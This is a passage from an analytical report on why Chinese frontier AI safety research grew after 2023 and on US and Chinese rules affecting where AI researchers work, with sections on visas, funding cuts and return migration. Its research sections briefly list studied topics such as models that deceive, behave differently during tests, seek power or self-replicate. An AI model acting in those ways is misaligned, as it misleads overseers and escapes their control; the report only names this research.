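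The honours that Concordia recorded also suggest that senior computer scientists added safety research to existing laboratories. In seven of the 11 groups, at least one person guiding the safety papers ranked among the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations, in a list using data up to 2022. Most of those citations must have come from earlier work on other subjects. Concordia took the honours as a sign that the groups' safety research would be good.

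Five of the 13 groups on Concordia's first list, from October 2023, had not published enough on frontier safety to stay on it seven months later, although Concordia had also raised its standard. An established professor can try out a new topic by giving it to one student, so dropping it later takes little effort.

This explains who did much of the work. It does not explain why people with such different careers started at nearly the same time.

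### Learning from published research

Chinese researchers can learn about Western alignment research by reading it. If they mostly learned this way, their papers should resemble Western ones, appear soon after them and come from people with all kinds of training.

Labenz reviewed recent Chinese papers on subjects such as deception, models that behave differently during tests, and models' internal workings, and found a close Western counterpart for nearly every one. *R²AI* (2025), with Zhou Bowen as last author, cites a Western proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees in its opening paragraph. One large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to write a daily report on American discussions of AI safety.

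Recruitment would also produce papers that resemble Western ones, so the resemblance alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Groups whose leaders never held a long post abroad are a better test. Yang Min, who was not recruited from the United States, led a team that worked on self-replication at about the same time as Palisade, a US group.

Labenz saw another example near the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A speaker presented a way to confine dangerous knowledge to particular parts of a model so that its developer could switch those parts off. The American company AE Studio and Anthropic published a very similar method the same month. Both teams were probably building on published ideas, unless one had seen the other's unpublished work. An American paper had described the basic technique in October 2024.

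Chinese groups also take up published research more in some subjects than in others. In Concordia's 2024 count, alignment was the most common subject and interpretability, the study of the inner workings of large models, was rare, although Western papers on both were equally easy to download. Interpretability may have needed skills or computing power that fewer groups had, and hiring a specialist from abroad could make more difference there than in a subject local groups already know.

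### International dialogues

Scientists from China and the West have met five times at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua founded the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Later meetings were in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the London meeting in April 2026, the participants warned that people with little technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

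If the dialogues drove the research, output should have risen after them, first at the institutions that took part. Concordia's monthly average did more than double just after the first meeting. The British government's AI Safety Summit followed in November 2023, where China signed a declaration calling for research on frontier AI safety. But many papers published that winter must have begun before either meeting. Groups at Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Microsoft were also publishing by then, so the new work extended well beyond the Tsinghua conveners.

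Concordia counted just eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to early 2024, and only two focused on frontier safety. These dialogues probably helped make the subject more respectable. A young professor facing a tenure review has less to fear from working on an unusual topic if a Turing Award winner at the same university has signed a statement about it.

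International recognition may also attract researchers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some Chinese experts comment or publish on AI safety largely to join a global class of farsighted scientists. That motive could apply equally to people trained in China and people trained abroad.

Yao and Zhang are also returnees. Yao left a professorship at Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, and Zhang had moved from the United States to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing by 1999. Both returned long before American investigators took an interest in talent programs. Neither leads a group listed in the table, but Yao is dean of the college that hosts the new hub and of the institute that hired He Tianxing and Lyu. Counting only group leaders may therefore understate the influence that returnees have on AI safety as deans and conveners.

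### Government priorities

The government does not seem to have driven the growth. If it had, research should have followed official statements and money and concentrated on the subjects officials cared about most. But university groups had already begun testing models for power-seeking when Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 of red lines that AI must not cross. At that time, the safety projects of China's industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security, according to Concordia.

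The national cybersecurity standards committee's new working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, held its first meeting on 31 March 2026. *AI Safety in China #26* lists the group's four vice-chairs, including one from a research institute of the police ministry. The committee's priorities for 2026 include data security, the protection of personal information and safeguards for AI agents.

The strongest language about AI risk dates from 2026. In July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster as AI advances. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing AI down, and some readers took it as the journal's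 own view. By then, Chinese groups were publishing more than 50 safety papers a month.

Officials may have helped researchers stay in the field. When a city names a key laboratory, its members gain a title to put on grant applications, and a standards committee gives researchers a use for their tests. Companies can also help researchers stay. On 18 November 2026, Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan agreed to open a joint AI safety centre with Alibaba. The centre starts with nine projects, on attacks against large models, the security of agents and devices, software security, and privacy, according to TMTPost's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心*. Most of these are security problems, which suggests that company funding will not necessarily lead professors to work on alignment.

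### The spread of language models

The arrival of powerful language models best explains the timing. If it was the cause, computer scientists would have turned to safety at roughly the same time wherever they had trained, once they had chatbots to study. Nine of the ten early papers in the table date from 2023 or 2024, and the exception came from a group that was already building dialogue programs. The fivefold yearly growth also came soon after ChatGPT and the first good open models.

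Concordia's counting rule makes this explanation look somewhat stronger than it is. The count mainly includes safety papers about large models and leaves out research on smaller ones, so it would have started close to zero in 2023 even if Chinese researchers had worked on AI safety for years. It would have excluded Huang's 2021 research and much of the older work on fooling image classifiers.

Chinese output of papers on responsible AI, a broader category that includes subjects such as privacy and fairness, has also risen quickly. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 812 Chinese papers in 2025, compared with 394 American ones. The United States had been ahead the year before. Because the category is so broad, these figures do not show that China leads in alignment. Faculty hiring is also too slow to reverse the order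 of two countries in one year, so much of the change must have come from people who already had posts, or from differences in what researchers submitted and conferences accepted.

Language models alone do not explain why some computer scientists chose to make chatbots safer rather than more capable. These computer scientists found questions to work on in published Western research, and the dialogues may have helped persuade them that the questions were respectable. A returnee who already knew the subject could suggest questions to students and colleagues and persuade them that the work was respectable, but most of the groups that led the field in 2024 had succeeded without one.

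## Since 2022: US rules, visas and funding cuts, and who has moved to China

In August 2022, six months after the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, Congress wrote many of the funding agencies' objections to talent programs into law in the CHIPS and Science Act. The act denies federal research grants to anyone taking part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", but it doesn't stop anyone from moving to China.

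### What makes a program malign

The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* has two parts, and a program has to meet both, according to the University of Tennessee's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program*. One part concerns the sponsor. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all count, as does any organisation based in one of them, so every university in mainland China meets this part.

Under the other part, the researcher must get some benefit from abroad, such as pay, research money, travel, a title or just a promise of future pay, and the exchange must meet at least one of nine conditions.

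| The researcher... | How it could arise in a Chinese offer |
|---|---|
| Hands over nonpublic information from a US organisation or federal project without permission | A new hire brings an employer's unreleased code |
| Must recruit other people to the program | The contract requires a certain number of postdocs to join |
| Opens a laboratory or takes a post in breach of a federal grant's terms | A professor takes a second chair that the grant forbids |
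| Can't end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances | A five-year term has no notice period |
| Has less capacity for the federal project, or must largely duplicate it | A "shadow lab" repeats the American experiments |
| Must apply for and win the foreign government's research money, with the foreign host as recipient | The job depends on winning a national award |
| Must leave the US university or funder out of acknowledgements | Papers may list only the Chinese address |
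| Must hide the arrangement from the US employer or agency | The contract has a secrecy clause |
| Has a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks the grant's terms | Two employers each expect full-time work |

The law bars agencies from using the ban to stop researchers from giving talks, publishing uncontrolled scientific information, joining open exchanges, or advising a foreign student at a university. White House guidance, quoted in the University of Arkansas' *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, also permits sabbaticals and visiting posts that don't conflict with the funding agency's interests. A professor from Boston could therefore normally speak at a safety symposium in Beijing, or spend a term there. The law's own protections don't apply if an institution or talent program on a Defense Department list funds or runs the activity.

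Agencies apply the ban by requiring the people they designate, in practice mostly a project's senior researchers, to certify that they are not in a malign program, both when they apply and every year while the grant lasts. Their university must certify that these people know the rule and have complied. Under the U.S. Code, agencies had until August 2024 to adopt these policies, and the certification requirements don't apply to grants that researchers had won or applied for before then. The White House was supposed to publish common guidelines within 180 days of the Act, but the University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* dates them to 14 February 2024, about a year late.

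Researchers also have to disclose foreign talent contracts that are not malign. Charles Lieber and Franklin Tao were prosecuted for hiding their Chinese posts, but a professor today can lose a grant because of one clause in the contract, even after reporting everything.

### One job or two

An assistant professor in Michigan who resigns, moves to Hangzhou and gives up every American grant no longer has anything to certify. The Hangzhou contract could require them to recruit postdocs and win Chinese grants, and the Act would not apply to it. Trade secret law would still apply to anything they took from an American employer.

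The months before resignation are riskier, above all if a Chinese host has made the job depend on winning the Overseas Young Scientists Fund. This could meet the sixth condition in the table, because the candidate must win Chinese government money that goes to the host. But the Act does not define "required", and it could also be argued that nobody has required the candidate to win anything, especially if the host would hire them anyway. Someone with a federal grant should have their current university's lawyers read the letter before signing it.

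If the professor instead keeps the Michigan job and works in Hangzhou for two paid months a year, the arrangement could still be legal and compatible with a federal grant, provided that Michigan and the agency consented, the work did not overlap, and the professor could leave on reasonable notice. The contracts that Senate investigators described in 2019 would not qualify, because their secrecy clauses alone meet the eighth condition. Even with a contract that did qualify, the professor would have to sign a certificate every year and could make an error in it. The Act therefore adds to the pressure that earlier investigations had put on part-time posts.

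Many AI safety researchers have no certificate to sign, because they work at companies or at nonprofits that live on donations.

### The price of staying in the United States

Unlike the CHIPS Act, the measures of 2025 and 2026 affect foreigners at the start of their careers. Many foreign graduates first work in the United States under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them stay on a student visa for one to three years after a degree. Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* ("Where do the world's young people want to do research?", December 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has set a price of $100,000 for OPT, with $70,000 due first.

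The next step is usually the H-1B, a work visa for skilled employees. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new ones, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). A large AI company could pay that for someone it badly wanted, but a university hiring a postdoc would find it much harder, since the fee exceeds most postdocs' annual pay.

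Huxiu also reports that student visas fell by 23% and international applications for doctorates starting in 2026 by 21%. These figures cover all nationalities, so the change among Chinese AI students could be larger or smaller. Proclamation 10043, the 2020 visa order, is an additional barrier only for Chinese applicants. In a Washington Post article relayed by Phoenix, Damien Ma of Carnegie China, a Beijing-focused research centre, urged the US government to revoke it.

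Funding cuts affect people who already have laboratories. Huxiu counts more than 8,000 grants that the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and other agencies froze or ended. Shi and colleagues found that the scientists who turned down Young Thousand Talents were those with their own grants and faculty jobs abroad, so losing a grant removes one of the main reasons to refuse. Lu Wuyuan, a protein chemist who left the University of Maryland for Fudan University in 2020, told CNN there was a "clear surge in the number ...".

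Europe is also recruiting these researchers. The European Research Council offers researchers who move to Europe up to 2 million euros extra for a laboratory, several times the largest award from China's overseas fund. A French scheme has supported 46 scholars, 41 of them from the United States. But Europe pays lower salaries and has few permanent posts, so the number who move there is likely to stay small.

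### Easier to enter China, harder to leave

China introduced the K visa in October 2025 for young foreigners in science and technology. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, so they can look for work after they arrive. This makes little difference to professors, whose universities would invite them anyway, and none to returnees with Chinese passports. It could help younger researchers who were born in China but have become US citizens. They would need a visa because China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and its citizens automatically lose their Chinese nationality if they settle abroad and take another.

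The Chinese government has also made it harder for some AI researchers to travel abroad. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). By May 2026 people doing important AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). It is unclear exactly who is affected. Academics and other public employees have had holds on their passports for years, but extending controls to private companies was new.

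In April 2026 Chinese officials blocked the founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had bought, from leaving China. Outbound investment rules that took effect in July restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

A broader regulation came into force on 15 September 2026. It allows ministries to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules on exports or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, Sinocism translation, 2026). Bans on two other grounds are limited to between six months and three years, but a ban on this ground has no fixed limit (Zhou, *China's new exit and entry regulation*, 2026). Officials must normally give written reasons,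 but may withhold them in national security cases.

The regulation is narrower than some accounts suggest. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, write that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval and that authorities can't ban someone solely because of their job or employer. But they list AI researchers among those who should take particular care, and advise firms to check what a traveller might disclose, including in conversation.

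For an alignment professor, the risk of traveling abroad probably depends on the work. Discussing a published paper in London reveals nothing new, but a professor who tests a Chinese company's unreleased models may know things that the company or the commerce ministry regards as controlled technology. Such access is valuable for safety research, so the most useful industry partnerships may also make travel the riskiest.

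Ma thinks heavy controls could backfire. "Carrots are more important than sticks," he told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. A researcher in California may well hesitate to move somewhere that could later stop them from leaving.

### More authors in China, and why

Most of today's leading AI researchers started out in China, and more of them work there than in any other country. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Ma and Binyi Yang, traced researchers with papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. It found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

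These figures don't show that researchers moved from the United States to China. The study classifies people by where they took their first degree. In 2022, 46% had done so in China, and 57% of those people worked there. By 2025 the figures were 57% and 69%. Multiplying each pair gives the share of all authors who both started in China and worked there:

2022: 0.46 × 0.57 = 26%

2025: 0.57 × 0.69 = 39%

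This group accounts for almost all of China's gain. If the proportion working in China had stayed at 57%, the 2025 result would have been about 32%. So roughly half the gain came from the growing number of authors with Chinese first degrees, and the other half from a higher proportion of them working in China.

The second half still mixes returnees with other authors. An author who went from Tsinghua to Princeton and back counts towards the 69%, and so does one who did every degree at Tsinghua. Ma and Yang emphasise people who never left. Chinese graduates can find AI jobs more easily at home, and American visas have become harder to get.

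Researchers at Stanford examined the careers of more than 200 people at DeepSeek, a leading AI company. More than half had never left China for study or work, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. A follow-up by Stanford and the Hoover Institution, described in Hsiao's *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (2026), found that China was also winning back people who had spent years at American institutions.

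The American share of NeurIPS authors fell between 2019 and 2025, but the number of authors at American institutions rose. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. An earlier study placed 59% of its 2019 sample at American institutions. With the sample's average of just under four authors per paper, that is at most about 3,300 people. In 2025, a 34% share of 25,677 authors is about 8,800. The two studies define an author's location slightly differently, but the difference is too small to turn this increase into a decline.

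A change in sampling also weakens the comparison with 2022. The 2025 edition used the 10,280 authors, about 40% of the total, whose full careers the researchers could trace from profiles on OpenReview, the site that handles submissions. The previous edition used a much smaller random sample. If authors in one country fill in their profiles more carefully than others do, the new figures will overstate that country's share. This probably can't explain a swing from 19 points behind to 7 points ahead, but it makes the exact size of the lead less certain.

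### What the ratio of 30 to one compares

*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The New York Times, October 2026) presents a very different picture. It cites a ratio from the same Carnegie study of one American working on AI in China for every 30 Chinese researchers doing so in the United States. In 2022 the ratio was one to 46.

Both numbers in the ratio are counts of people living outside the country of their first degree, so they exclude people who went home. But IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) presents the ratio as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America, which makes it sound like the rate at which researchers return home.

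Roughly 100 of the more than 4,000 authors working in China had foreign first degrees, an estimate based on two of the study's figures. About 5,860 authors had Chinese first degrees, and 31% of them, or some 1,800, worked outside China. The study puts China's net loss at 1,729 researchers, and the estimate is the difference between that and the 1,800. Some of the 100 were probably Chinese citizens who had gone abroad at 18 and come back, whom the study would class as foreign.

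China can employ the most researchers while recruiting few foreigners because it trains so many people itself. Its new visa and grants could change this, but the 2025 data came too early to tell. Papers were due that May, five months before the K visa began, and most authors had chosen where to study or work years earlier. The data also came too early to show the effects of the latest American fees and cuts.

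### Counts of people who left

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on AI researchers leaving the United States. It began with 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, of whom 100 had a Chinese first degree and were studying or working at an American institution. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 had joined Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

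Five of the ten became professors at leading Chinese universities, two founded companies, and two took senior jobs at large technology firms. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 were professors in the United States.

The study covers only 100 people, so from sampling error alone the true rate of return could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. It also classifies institutions by where they have their headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as being at an American institution. But the group included people who were students in 2019 and were free to leave when they graduated, and the study period included the pandemic and the last years of the China Initiative. If those years had driven most Chinese AI researchers out of the United States, the results would show it.

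People who arrived later may behave differently. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA, an Asian business news site, that about 30% of the AI researchers around him go back to China. This is one person's impression, but the people he describes are deciding now, under the new rules.

In a larger, preliminary count, researchers at Princeton and Harvard found 668 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese origin who gave up American posts between 2022 and 2026. The Wall Street Journal published the count in November 2026. It reached many Chinese readers through a column by Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, under a headline about scientists "defecting" from the United States. But Hu wrote in the column that the 668 went to various countries, including China.

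Xie and colleagues found that two-thirds of the scientists departing in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong. If the same proportion applies here, about 450 would have gone there, or around 100 a year across all scientific fields. We can't calculate a departure rate because there is no total for Chinese-origin faculty, and we can't tell whether departures rose because there is no comparable count for the years before 2022.

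| Source | Who counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 NeurIPS authors of any origin | 2025 | 41% work in China, 34% in the United States |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees, at US institutions in 2019 | 2019 to 2025 | 87 stayed, 10 went to China, 3 elsewhere |
| Princeton and Harvard researchers | Tenured and tenure-track scientists of Chinese origin leaving US posts | 2022 to 2026 | 668, to all countries |
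| CNN, as cited by Hu | Researchers working in the US who joined Chinese institutions full-time | From 2024 | At least 85 |
| Ru and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese authors in selective journals who moved to China from anywhere | 2022 | 1,409 |

The last figure is much larger than the others because it includes postdocs and people returning from Europe, Japan and elsewhere. CNN's figure is small because reporters mainly find people whose moves make news. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) is a similar list that includes the Nobel Prize winner Omar Yaghi and the computer vision researcher Ling Haibin.

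Hu also cites a much larger figure of 535,600 students who returned to China in 2025, 40,600 more than the year before. Most had finished a degree abroad and were looking for an ordinary job, so the figure is useful for understanding the Chinese labour market but is very weak evidence about professors.

### Liu Jun goes home

The statistician Liu Jun was one of the best-known scientists to move. He was born on Tsinghua's campus in 1965, earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago and became a tenured professor at Harvard in 2000. In August 2025 he joined Tsinghua full-time to run its new department of statistics and data science.

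Liu decided to go shortly before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, so the visa fees and grant cuts that followed can't explain his move. According to Hu's column, which draws on Liu's interview with the Wall Street Journal, Tsinghua's pay was no better than his pay in America. Liu wanted to be near his mother and to build a department at a famous university. At the welcome ceremony he spoke of patriotism and a love of teaching and research, according to Mothership (2025), a Singaporean news site. Such remarks are common at ceremonies, but he also gave CNN family reasons and said he saw no "systemic attempt" to exploit the changes in America.

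He had also kept a connection to Tsinghua for 20 years. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that he became a visiting professor there in 2005 and led the creation of the university's statistics centre in 2015, all while at Harvard. These ties would have made him easier to recruit than most people. A younger statistician who wanted to do the same today while holding federal grants would need to check every paid appointment against the nine conditions, and might reasonably decide against it.

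Liu lost a joint project with Harvard colleagues when he moved. He said that naming him as a co-author might cause them problems, which he thought rather silly. The CHIPS Act doesn't forbid them to publish with him, and it directs agencies not to interfere with ordinary publication. But Harvard was fighting the administration over the university's ties to China, among other things, so its professors had good reason to avoid anything they might have to explain. If American co-authors react the same way when an alignment researcher moves, the researcher could lose the collaborators who made the hire worthwhile.

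Liu now wants to hire people like himself, born in China and trained at leading American universities. He says some have ageing parents and some want to be close to China's technology industry. American policy cannot easily strengthen or weaken these motives.

### What follows for AI safety faculty

None of these studies counts AI safety researchers separately. The best available guide is the group of 100 that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, five of whom became professors in China within six years. If 200 researchers of Chinese origin now work on AI safety in the United States, which is only an assumption, the same rate would give China about ten new safety professors over six years, or fewer than two a year. Even three times that rate would produce about five a year across all Chinese universities.

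Safety researchers might return more often than that group did, because many are young and have fewer ties to the United States. He Tianxing and Lyu Kaifeng both took their posts at Tsinghua soon after finishing their training. But companies compete with universities for returnees. Ma says pay at Chinese AI firms is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026), so researchers no longer have to take a university job to live near home. At a company, they may have little say over whether they work on safety.

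The new visa costs could send more researchers back to China while making fewer of them eligible for its main national award, the Overseas Young Scientists Fund. The fund normally requires 36 months of work abroad, and a science graduate can work in the US on OPT for up to three years, which is just long enough. A new PhD graduate who can't find an employer willing to pay $100,000 may leave sooner and have to ask for an exemption.

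In the long run, the fall in applications may matter more than the fees. A student who would have started a doctorate at Berkeley in 2026 might have joined a safety group there and been ready for a Chinese faculty job in about 2033. If that student stays at Tsinghua instead, China keeps a good researcher but has one fewer who could bring back an alignment agenda from Berkeley. The student would have to learn alignment from papers, visitors and professors already in China, and could visit Berkeley only if both governments allowed it.
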